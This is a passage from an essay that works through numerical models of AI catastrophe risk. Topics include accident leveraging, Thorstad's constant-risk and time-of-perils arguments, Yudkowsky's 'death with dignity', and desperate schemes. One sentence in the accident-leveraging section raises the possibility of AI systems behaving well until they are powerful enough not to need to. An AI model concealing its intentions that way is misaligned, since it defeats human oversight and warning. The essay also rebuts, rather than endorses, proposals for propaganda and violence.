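Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures are bad for one climb, they are bad for every climb, so looking at many climbs changes nothing. This overlooks that safer climbs last longer, so there are fewer falls in the same period. Suppose that AI starts again from nothing after each failure, and that the harm a failure would do grows by 10 units a year. Over eight years, failing every two years does 4 × 20 = 80 units of harm, and failing every four years also does 2 × 40 = 80. Safety work makes the total worse only if that harm grows by more each year.

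AI is also unlikely to start again from nothing after an accident, because developers still have their models, chips and knowledge, whereas a climber who falls is back on the ground. If AI keeps getting more powerful regardless of failures, failing every two years causes 20 + 40 + 60 + 80 = 200 units of harm over the eight years, while failing every four years causes 40 + 80 = 120. Safety work that halves how often AI fails therefore makes the first failure twice as bad but lowers the total harm by 40%.

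An early failure is therefore preferable mainly if it prevents later ones. The authors consider the possibility that a serious first failure would end all climbing forever, while a mild one would not. They call this somewhat naive but admit that they have no decisive argument against it. However, their own case needs a similar assumption, because letting a small failure happen just adds to the total harm if it doesn't stop or slow AI.

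We could also learn by studying working AI systems in the years before any failure. Cappelen and colleagues say less about this, though they doubt that safety research can keep up. Such research might reduce the damage even if failure is certain. In the illustration, delay before year 10 is worthwhile if each year of study lowers the eventual harm by more than 6, because the harm then grows by less than the 4 that the year is worth. Nobody has measured the real reduction. Cappelen and colleagues are pessimistic about bottlenecks, which amounts to guessing that it is low.

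The companion paper is more hopeful about learning from accidents. It recommends "accident leveraging", which means using an accident that has already happened to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this would work. AI companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, and a near-extinction might come too late for a ban to help. There may also be no warning if AI systems behave well until they are powerful enough not to need to. Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for a goal that may never be reached.

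Some people propose using the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI to build a movement for an AI ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that such anger has usually delayed automation rather than stopped it, although New Jersey still forbids drivers from pumping their own gasoline under a law inspired partly by fear of automation. Accident leveraging means putting more effort into turning an accident into policy, and they also deny that this involves causing accidents or allowing them in any morally important sense.

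That defense doesn't work in the climber's case, because whoever refuses her the chalk does so to make her fall early. Whoever withholds safety work for the same reason accepts deaths that the work would have prevented. In practice, as Sterri and Skjelbred point out, people who have done nothing to prevent an accident will also struggle to use it convincingly as an argument for safety.

An accident may also fail to change what AI companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build AGI as a game in which the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe harms all the players. A warning shot, a disaster well short of extinction, might convince a company that the catastrophe would be worse than it had thought. But holding back would not protect the company, because it would suffer just as much if a rival caused the catastrophe. If it also believed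 it was more likely than its rivals to build AGI safely, the warning would give it a reason to go faster. In this model, a warning shot slows the race only if it changes the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for the harm they cause.

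## A constant risk of extinction in every century

If every century carries the same risk of extinction, however small, humanity is certain to die out eventually. Someone could conclude that making this century safer is pointless.

Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Some philosophers consider reducing it astronomically valuable, because humanity might last for billions of years if it avoids catastrophe. Many of them also think the risk is high. Toby Ord, for example, puts it at one in six by 2100. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses a simple model with a constant risk of 20% per century to argue that these two beliefs are hard to reconcile. He accepts that reducing the risk is worth something, but doubts that it is worth as much as many people think.

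### The value of the future

An earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits the model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, every century carries the same risk r, and extinction is worth 0 and ends everything. Let V be the value of the future. With probability 1 − r we survive this century, gain v and then face the same prospects as before, so

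V = (1 − r)(v + V)

and solving for V gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, the future is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4v, or four more centuries on average. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave all later centuries as they were. Our chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v + V, which equals v/r, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

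The value of halving this century's risk is the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20% adds ten percentage points to the chance of getting a future worth 5v, while halving a risk of 2% adds one point to the chance of getting a future worth 50v. Both gains equal 0.5v, or half the value of a century.

Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v. That is a lot, since v is a hundred years of life for everyone, but most real projects would remove only a tiny fraction of the risk. Thorstad considers a project that removes a trillionth of it. If ten billion people live in a century, the project is worth a hundredth of a life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good. He grants that some safety work could be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today.

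### A safe century or a lower risk forever

After one perfectly safe century, humanity would again face a 20% risk of extinction in each century to come. The safe century therefore only delays every possible date of extinction by a hundred years. By the same reasoning, making the next N centuries safe would gain Nv.

Halving the risk permanently raises the value of the future from 4v to 0.9/0.1 = 9v, a gain of 5v. In general, removing a fraction f of the risk from every century adds

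f/(1 − f) × v/r

| Change | Value of the future | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4v | 10.7% | 1 in 70,000 |
| No risk this century | 5v | 13.4% | 1 in 56,000 |
| No risk for five centuries | 9v | 32.8% | 1 in 23,000 |
| Half the risk in every century | 9v | 34.9% | 1 in 194 |

Permanently halving the risk to 10% a century doesn't strictly avoid extinction, which is still certain in the end. But it is closer to avoidance than a delay is, because it makes extinction less likely in every century that we reach. The gain from a permanent reduction grows without limit as f approaches 1, whereas a safe century is never worth more than 1v. Five safe centuries are worth exactly as much as the permanent halving, but they leave humanity far less likely to last for 5,000 years.

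Few policies last forever. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends Ord's model to 20 combinations of risk and growth, and finds that the duration of a policy's effects matters a great deal. In the example, halving the risk for k centuries adds 5v × (1 − 0.9^k), which is 0.5v for one century, 3.3v for ten and 4.4v for twenty. Most of the benefit of a permanent policy therefore comes in the first thousand years, because humanity probably won't survive longer than that.

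### Why pessimism lowers the value of safety

In the model, removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, although people usually assume that a higher risk makes prevention more important. When progress is measured in percentage points, a higher risk makes prevention less valuable. Lowering this century's risk by one point is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% per century, but 0.5v if it is 2%, because the lower risk leaves a longer expected future to save.

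The pessimist's problem remains even if future centuries are worth more than ours, with more people living better lives. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth a hundred times as much. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

| Risk in each century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
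|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |

Growth makes safety more valuable at every level of risk, but it raises that value much more for the optimist, because the best centuries come last and humanity is very unlikely to reach them if the risk is 20% per century.

The same pessimism makes a desperate gamble look better. Suppose a gamble either gives humanity a thousand safe centuries or destroys it at once. If the risk of extinction without the gamble is 20% a century, we give up a future worth 4v by gambling, so the break-even chance of success is only 0.4%. If the risk is 0.1% a century, we give up 999v, and the break-even chance rises to 99.9%.

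### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best response is to claim that the risk is high now but will soon fall. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis, usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. He imagined that civilizations acquire the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that those that survive this period live in relative safety.

Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and much lower after that. Let V_safe be the value of the future once the dangerous period is over. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

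fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period and is never more than 1v. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, fr, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future, and it can be enormous. The next table gives the value of removing all of this century's risk when r is 20%.

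| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16v | 160v | 1,600v |
| 10 centuries | 3.6v | 28v | 269v |
| 20 centuries | 1.3v | 3.9v | 30v |
| 50 centuries | 1v | 1v | 1v |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance on every day of a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should do a great deal to stay alive, since she has a 64% chance of surviving until Monday. The second is almost certain to die, so it makes more sense for her to enjoy the time she has.

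One suggested reason the risk would fall so far is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as a single community instead of as rival nations. Thorstad replies that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting them with everyone else would multiply the number of people each protects by at most twenty. Another suggested reason is that we will settle other planets. This would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 for the next century. A small colony on Mars would be much less help against an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI.

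He sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for instance if one well-meaning system gained the power to manage every other risk. This is a large omission, because many people believe in the time of perils for this reason.

### Doubts about a constant risk

The constant-risk model implies extreme confidence about humanity's long-term future, even though it looks modest. At a risk of 20% a century, the chance that humanity lasts another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, is one in 10^969. It is hard to imagine evidence that would justify such confidence.

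Rendall makes a similar point in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024). The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century, which Rendall finds plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which he doesn't. He argues that we are exposed to nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist, but may have to get through the arrival of superintelligence only once. If we survive it, or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, that danger may be gone for good. He puts the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why he had chosen 5%, he said it was a subjective judgment, though he was confident that 0.5% would be too low.

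Even a small chance of lasting safety makes a big difference. Suppose we are 90% sure that the risk will always be 20%, and give a 10% chance to a dangerous period of two centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%. Removing all of this century's risk is then worth

0.9 × 1v + 0.1 × 160v = 16.9v

which is only about a tenth of what it would be worth if we were sure of the time of perils, but 17 times as much as under a constant risk. If the later risk were one in a million per century, a 1% chance of the time of perils would be enough to make this century's safety worth about 1,600v.

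Being unsure which constant risk we face doesn't make removing this century's risk more valuable. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century, the future is worth about 500v on average, far more than the 4v it is worth if the risk is known to be 20%. But removing this century's risk is worth 1v in either case, so it is also worth 1v on average. It is worth more only if the risk may be high now and low later.

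Thorstad called the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis "inconclusive". The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that this overlooks the importance of small probabilities, since a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that 1% may be far too generous, because the hypothesis combines several claims: that the risk is now 10% or 20% a century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will stay low for perhaps a billion years. He adds that one can also invent hypotheses with huge stakes on the other side, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that future a probability below one in 10^100.

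Yetter-Chappell responded that the carols are not remotely as credible as the time of perils, and that he used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He is right that we can't ignore a hypothesis just because it is unproven, or even probably false. But Thorstad is right that the probability needs an argument, and the table gives some idea of how strong that argument has to be. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century, a probability of about 0.6% is enough to double the value of making this century safe. If the period lasts ten centuries, the probability has to be nearly 4%. A one-in-a-million chance of either would add almost nothing, so anyone who relies on such small probabilities also has to assume an extraordinarily long or rich future.

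The low risk also has to last. At a constant risk of 0.01% a century, the future is worth 9,999v. If the risk returned to 20% for one century in every fifty, the future would be worth less than 250v. Rethink Priorities regards a series of such high-risk periods, or "great filters", as more plausible than the time of perils, which has only one.

A chance of lasting safety also makes desperate gambles less attractive. If humanity has a 10% chance of getting the thousand safe centuries without the gamble, the break-even chance rises from 0.4% to 10.4%.

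### Whether policy would bring the risk down

Economists have tried to find a mechanism that would make the hazard fall, rather than just hope that it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the fact that humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard, added up over all future time, comes to a finite total. A constant hazard adds up to infinity, and so does one that falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. A hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t² has a finite total.

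In their main model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people give something up. The hazard is

δ = c × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and c, α and β are positive constants. A lower x could mean banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety could lower the hazard.

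Poor societies have good reason to accept new risks, because extra consumption matters a lot to them. As people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them and they have more to lose by dying, so they are willing to pay more for safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the best policy eventually makes the risk of extinction in each period shrink exponentially, and humanity has some chance of surviving forever. Otherwise, extinction is certain even under the best policy.

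In one simulation, the risk of catastrophe is now about 0.1% a year, the Stern Review's figure. It rises for about another 25 years and then falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. The total future risk equals that of 430 years at today's level. If the risk instead stayed at 0.1% a year forever, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be zero.

In this model, if technology stopped advancing, the hazard would never fall to zero and catastrophe would be inevitable. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, because humanity spends less time in the dangerous period. The result is less clear if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them, since stopping could then avoid the worst ones. A newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes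 that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

Thorstad criticized Aschenbrenner's earlier solo version of the model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when most pessimists worry about technology. The new model largely fixes this. He also objected that the model assumes a planner who chooses the best policy for everyone, while each country would rather let others pay for the world's safety. This objection is harder to meet. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that current work on AI safety falls short of what the risk justifies, which is some evidence that real governments don't behave like the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of their numbers to make the illustration clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

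### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which seems to give delay almost no value. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million, so raising the chance of having that future by one point is worth more than avoiding a 10-million-year delay in starting it.

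But his comparison is about a delay in settling space, which loses some of the benefits. Delaying extinction gives us more time, so the comparison doesn't imply that postponing it by 10 million years would be worth only one percentage point of risk. In the constant-risk model, lowering this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, as much as postponing extinction by five years.

The comparison also counts the time lost to a delay but not the risk of extinction during it. If that risk were 20% a century until humanity settled space, a delay of four and a half years would remove 1% of the chance of ever getting there, and after 10 million years there would be practically no chance left. Bostrom's figure makes sense if the risk is concentrated in a few events that we can make safer by taking our time. He noted in 2003 that, on a person-affecting view, people would also have to weigh safety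 against the chance of dying before the benefits arrived, which is the trade-off in his later work on superintelligence.

He concluded that anyone who wants to maximize total well-being should prioritize reducing existential risk above everything else. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, object that this conclusion assumes nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best. We may also be able to affect which values and institutions last, and so how good the future is if we survive. In the constant-risk model, their objection is stronger when the risk is high. At 20% a century, making every future century 25% better would raise the value of the future from 4v to 5v, as much as removing all of this century's risk would.

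## Plans that only work if the forecast of doom is wrong

A hypothesis that is probably false can account for most of the expected value of a decision, as with the time of perils. Someone who expects doom may go further and act as if such a hypothesis were true. She reasons that her plan will almost certainly fail, but that if it can't work, everyone will die anyway, so she may as well assume it will work.

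Eliezer Yudkowsky raised and rejected this argument in a post about "death with dignity" on April 1, 2022. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment and that survival was out of reach, so people should try to die with slightly more dignity, by which he meant improving humanity's odds even if they stayed terrible. Some readers took the post for an April Fools' joke, but Ladish (2022) points out in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that Yudkowsky had said much the same on other days.

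### Counting progress in bits

Yudkowsky measures dignity in log odds. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

When the odds of survival are measured on a base-2 logarithmic scale, the unit is the bit, and one more bit doubles the odds. At a 50% chance of survival, the odds are 1 to 1, and doubling them to 2 to 1 raises the chance to about 67%. At a 0.1% chance, the odds are 1 to 999, and doubling them to 2 to 999 raises the chance to only about 0.2%.

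The last column of the table uses the values from the first worked example, in which escape is worth 100 and the time left before the catastrophe is worth 10.

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 15 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
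| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Expected value depends on how many percentage points an action adds to the chance of survival. Gaining one bit, which means doubling the odds, adds about 167 times as many points at 50% as at 0.1%, so effort matters most when the outcome is in doubt. Yudkowsky recognized this, writing that he had fought hardest when he thought the chance was around 50% and was now trying a little less hard. He recommended measuring progress in log odds mainly as a way to stay motivated, since doubling a chance that rounds to zero doesn't feel like an achievement.

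Log odds are also useful for valuing work that many people share. Starting from 0.1%, ten projects worth one bit each would raise the chance of survival to just over 50%. The first would add a tenth of a percentage point and the last almost 17 points. So if someone expects many others to contribute, a project that looks pointless by itself may still be valuable.

She may also be wrong about the starting point. When a colleague surveyed MIRI's researchers about a year before the post, only five replied, and they put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. If we weight these answers equally and assume the same piece of work would add one bit whichever is right, the work raises the chance of survival by about 11 percentage points on average. The three lowest risk estimates account for 90% of that gain.

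Forecasts still differ widely. A review in Lawfare in December 2025 noted that Yudkowsky's pessimism had remained stable since the post. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* disputes the view that we are virtually certain to die soon, and warns that this view could be very damaging if many people adopted it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher whose proposals Yudkowsky had dismissed as hopeless, gives a 50% chance of disaster if AI developers press ahead as fast as they can. If Christiano is right, the value of a bit is close to its maximum.

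### Assuming away the likely outcome

Part of the argument for acting as if a plan will work is sound. The sure-thing principle implies that a world where everyone dies at the same time whatever we do should not influence our choice, so we can concentrate on the worlds where our work might matter.

But those aren't the same as the worlds where one particular plan works. Suppose that ordinary safety work gives humanity a 3% chance of survival, through some stroke of luck that nobody can yet foresee. A bold plan would save everyone if a certain assumption is true. It would also take half the resources away from ordinary work, and so halve the 3% if the assumption is false. If the assumption has a 1% chance of being true, the chance of survival with the plan is

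0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.015 ≈ 2.5%

The plan makes survival less likely, even though it would work perfectly in the world it was designed for. It is worthwhile only if the assumption has at least a 1.5% chance of being true. Someone who takes the assumption as true overlooks the second term, which covers all the harm the plan does if the assumption is false.

Yudkowsky's main complaint about desperate schemes is that they use up the money, people and trust needed to take advantage of unexpected good luck. He expects that if anyone survives, it will be because they kept working on the problem as it really looked and were ready when something went unexpectedly well. His complaint is therefore a claim about expected value, that these schemes reduce the chance of survival more than they increase it.

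Yudkowsky also objects that people make such assumptions repeatedly. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they tell themselves that if it's true they are doomed, so they may as well assume it's false. If each of three independent assumptions has a 10% chance of being true, all three hold in only one world in a thousand. A plan that guaranteed survival in that world would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, no more than a single bit of progress adds when that chance is 0.1%. He concludes that even if expected value could justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, we could do it only once.

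This is too strict if survival depends on several unlikely things. Ladish thinks it probably does, and that it's legitimate to work on one of them without expecting the others to go right. Suppose five things must all go right and each has a 20% chance. Doubling the chance of one of them doubles the chance of survival, from 0.032% to 0.064%. Someone working on that one hasn't made a mistake as long as she remembers that the other four must also go right. The assumptions may also depend on one another, in which case the probability shrinks more slowly with each added assumption than in the example.

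A person can follow a plan without believing it will succeed. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky describes a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed. He pictures himself getting up and lets the picture guide his body. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, and he doesn't tell himself he is more likely to get up than experience suggests.

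### How much harm a desperate scheme can do

Yudkowsky wrote that harebrained schemes are usually harmful, because the people who invent them dismiss objections by saying that we're all doomed otherwise. Such a scheme hasn't had to survive serious criticism, so it is probably worse than it looks. A commenter proposed reviving plans that people had rejected as too risky. The reply was that such plans are more attractive if their failure doesn't also destroy the futures that still had hope.

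But a failed scheme can destroy less when there is less hope to lose. If the chance of survival is 0.1%, a scheme with a real 1% chance of success is worth trying even if failure would eliminate every other hope, provided that failure doesn't bring the catastrophe forward. (In the first worked example, a scheme whose failure would kill everyone at once needs about a 10% chance of success, because we would also lose the time we have left.) Yudkowsky's pessimism about the baseline therefore weakens this objection, unless desperate schemes are even less likely to succeed than an unforeseen stroke of luck.

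He believes that they are. He wrote that in an unfamiliar field full of hidden obstacles, a plan that seems certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. These are rules of thumb with no data behind them. A steep discount is plausible for a technology that nobody has built, but his argument depends mostly on discounting all the way to zero. If a plan that seems to have a 40% chance had a 2% chance instead, some of the schemes he rejects would beat a baseline of 0.1%.

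### Breaking the rules for a small chance

One commenter wanted to use propaganda, halt the production of computer chips and set computing back by several years. This person thought even a one-in-100,000 improvement in the chance of survival would justify breaking ethical rules. With eight billion people at risk, that improvement would save 80,000 lives on average.

Others replied that most people can't judge odds this small and often misjudge whether a plan helps or harms. If the same plan had a one in 50,000 chance of ruining an effort that would otherwise have succeeded, it would lose 80,000 lives on average instead of saving them. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition. The commenter admitted to being poorly calibrated on probabilities below 1%.

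The commenter's plans were meant to buy time, perhaps three to six years. The reply was that everyone would almost certainly die even if the plan worked. This leaves out the value of the extra years. In the first worked example, six more years are worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by 6.6 percentage points. That is a large benefit if the years are good, but some ways of slowing technology would make life much worse. Extending the time left from ten years to sixteen is an improvement only if the sixteen years are, on average, more than 62.5% as good as the ten would have been. One participant imagined that a third world war could be a great thing because each side would bomb the other's chip factories, but it would be hard to meet the 62.5% condition during and after such a war.

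Another commenter warned that people terrified of death might risk condemning everyone to something worse. If a scheme could lead to lasting misery, extinction is not the worst possible outcome, and the scheme could make things worse even for a person with no hope of survival.

Yudkowsky also considers raising money by lying to the public about how much hope there is. He answers that if good people lied, their words would carry no information, and they couldn't coordinate with anyone when a real opportunity appeared. Similarly, he argues that people who think expected value recommends robbing banks to help the poor have usually counted the money but not the damage to trust, the chance of getting caught, or what would happen if others did the same.

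He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on a calculation. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. He concedes that breaking the rules might be arguable if it would save the world. But if it would only be one more failed attempt, he would rather die without having broken them.

### Looking for outs

Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's goal but finds the slogan "dying with dignity" depressing, partly because it usually refers to terminally ill people ending their own lives. He prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind and tries to limit her losses will usually still lose, so she should work out which cards could win her the game, called her outs, and play as if she will draw one.

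In the card game, this is good expected-value reasoning. Losing narrowly is worth no more than losing badly, so only the winning draws matter. The same is true for Dubins and Savage's gambler, who needs $10,000 by morning. The player also knows what is in her deck. Suppose she has 40 cards left and two could save her, each with a different line of play. Either line gives her a one in 40 chance, and by choosing one she gives up only the equal chance from the other.

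Several commenters objected that in practice nobody knows all their outs. A player who bets everything on the one out she can see may ruin others she hasn't noticed. One commenter pointed out that an out can simply be the next few turns going less badly than she fears, in which case ordinary careful play is usually better than a gamble. This possibility is the unforeseen luck in the earlier calculation, and it gives the same result.

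Ladish agrees that an out has to be real before anyone can play to it, and that most violent or crazy plans are unlikely to work. He thinks playing to your outs may mean spending most of your time searching for them, for example by exploring new alignment methods, recruiting talented researchers or finding policies that would slow an arms race. He describes this as Yudkowsky's strategy with a different mindset. The remaining disagreement is about which slogan leads to better behavior. Ladish worries more that people will stop trying to find good plans, while his critics worry that a few will carry out terrible ones. One critic noted that doing huge damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a slogan that inspires many good plans could still do harm on balance.

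### From dignity to a treaty

In 2022 Yudkowsky didn't think persuading AI companies to stop would achieve much. If DeepMind and Anthropic held back, he wrote, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Since then he has argued for a measure that would stop all of them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement he co-wrote, says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. When his book with Soares came out in September 2025, he told the New York Times that anything short of an effective treaty shutting AI down would be a "sad little consolation prize" (quoted in The Decoder, *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*).

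In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) describes a treaty under which countries would gather the specialized chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centers, and allow their use only under international supervision. As a last resort, governments would destroy an illegal data center with conventional weapons. He compares the treaty to the agreements that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which many people had once thought impossible without a world dictatorship.

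The treaty is also unlikely to succeed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe that MIRI's draft would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but concede that the political will doesn't yet exist. Campaigning for it still differs from the schemes that Yudkowsky rejects, because nobody has to pretend that the treaty will pass, and a failed campaign doesn't prevent other people from working on alignment. A treaty that passed but worked badly could do more harm than a failed campaign, and Bostrom lists ways that a pause might go wrong.

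Yudkowsky thinks that partial measures achieve very little. Closing one coal plant makes the world slightly cooler, but he thinks stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death, and by less than 5%, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. This resembles the bottom of the log-odds table, where the first few bits hardly change the chance of survival. But he gives no weight to the delay itself. At the earlier exchange rate, a lawful slowdown that gained a year would be worth as much as a 1.1-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival.

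Yudkowsky wrote the 2026 essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Critics had claimed that anyone who really believed in AI doom would have to support violence. He replies that desperation doesn't make a harmful act effective. A parent can't cure her child's terminal cancer by killing puppies, however certain she is of the diagnosis.

A commenter thought the comparison overlooked that an attacker sees his target as one of the causes of the danger. Yudkowsky's other argument answers this objection better. If one executive, researcher or company disappeared, others would buy the same chips and make the same discoveries a little later. The attack would also reduce public sympathy for the movement, making a treaty less likely. Another commenter, who had reviewed the research on protest, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones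 don't. A critic of that review suspected that journals are reluctant to publish studies in which violence succeeds. That is a fair worry about the statistics, but it doesn't affect Yudkowsky's point that an AI company's rivals would carry on without it.

### Saving for a future that may not come

The psychologist Paul Bloom once met a computer science professor who said there was a 99% chance that humans would go extinct within about ten years. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the question. Bloom suspected that the forecast had no effect on how the professor lived.

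Whether it should have an effect depends on three things. Let s be the chance of reaching retirement without a catastrophe, G the amount that a dollar grows to by then, and m how useful a dollar will be in retirement compared with now. Saving a dollar is better than spending it when

s × G × m > 1

At 5% a year above inflation, a dollar grows to $2.65 in twenty years.

| Usefulness of a dollar in retirement, compared with now | Chance of a normal retirement needed to justify saving it |
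|---|---|
| Half as useful | 75% |
| Equally useful | 38% |
| Three times as useful | 13% |
| Ten times as useful | 4% |

The bottom rows describe the first dollars a person saves, which may keep her out of poverty in old age, and the top row describes money for luxuries. Someone who sees an 80% chance of doom should therefore save less than her neighbors but still save something. The professor's 1% chance would justify saving a dollar only if it were about 38 times as useful to him later, so Bloom's question was a fair challenge to him, but it is a much weaker challenge to someone who puts the risk at 50%.

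The calculation treats saved money as useless until retirement, which makes saving look worse than it is. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, notes that Americans can usually empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus taxes. He recommends building up assets in general, since money may be valuable in a strange or dangerous future and could help people influence what happens.

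The timing of the catastrophe also matters. One commenter on a similar discussion imagined a 95% chance that the universe would disappear overnight, and said that we should plan for the other 5%. This is correct because there is hardly anything to spend money on before morning, so we lose almost nothing by acting as if the forecast were wrong. But if the catastrophe is ten years away, saving everything for the 5% chance that it never comes would mean giving up ten years of better living that we are almost sure to have.

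Spending everything at once is the opposite mistake. With a hazard of 10% a year, a person has a 59% chance of being alive in five years and a 35% chance of being alive in ten. If she takes out a ten-year loan that she never expects to repay, she has a better than one in three chance of having to repay it. Mowshowitz advises against such debts, apart from a mortgage. If she intends to repay the money, she has to start setting it aside, so she can't spend much more than before. He thinks borrowing could make sense for someone with a sufficiently confident forecast and a very good use for the money, but he doesn't believe anyone has grounds for so much confidence.

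The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky turned this disagreement into a bet. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030. A believer in doom can gain from such a bet only by using the money beforehand. He would make a real profit on average if the risk were above 50%, but with a bank loan at 3% a year above inflation, he would have owed about $147 in real terms after the same 13 years, and the bank could not have collected after an extinction either.

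Mowshowitz gives other reasons to keep a normal life going. People who haven't prepared for an ordinary future become anxious as it approaches, and find it harder to admit that they were wrong. Their families also depend on them in the meantime. He mentions nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they expected to die in a war. They lived to need the money, but he thinks their choice may not have been so crazy given how close the Cold War came to disaster.

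He also considers giving up on the future and just having a good time. He would move some pleasures forward, but he expects that a life of nothing else would feel empty within about a year, and even the shortest forecasts he has seen leave more time than that. He advises people to have children if they want them, because he would much rather exist for a while than never exist. That advice doesn't depend on the forecast being wrong, since a child's early years can be good even if there are no later ones.
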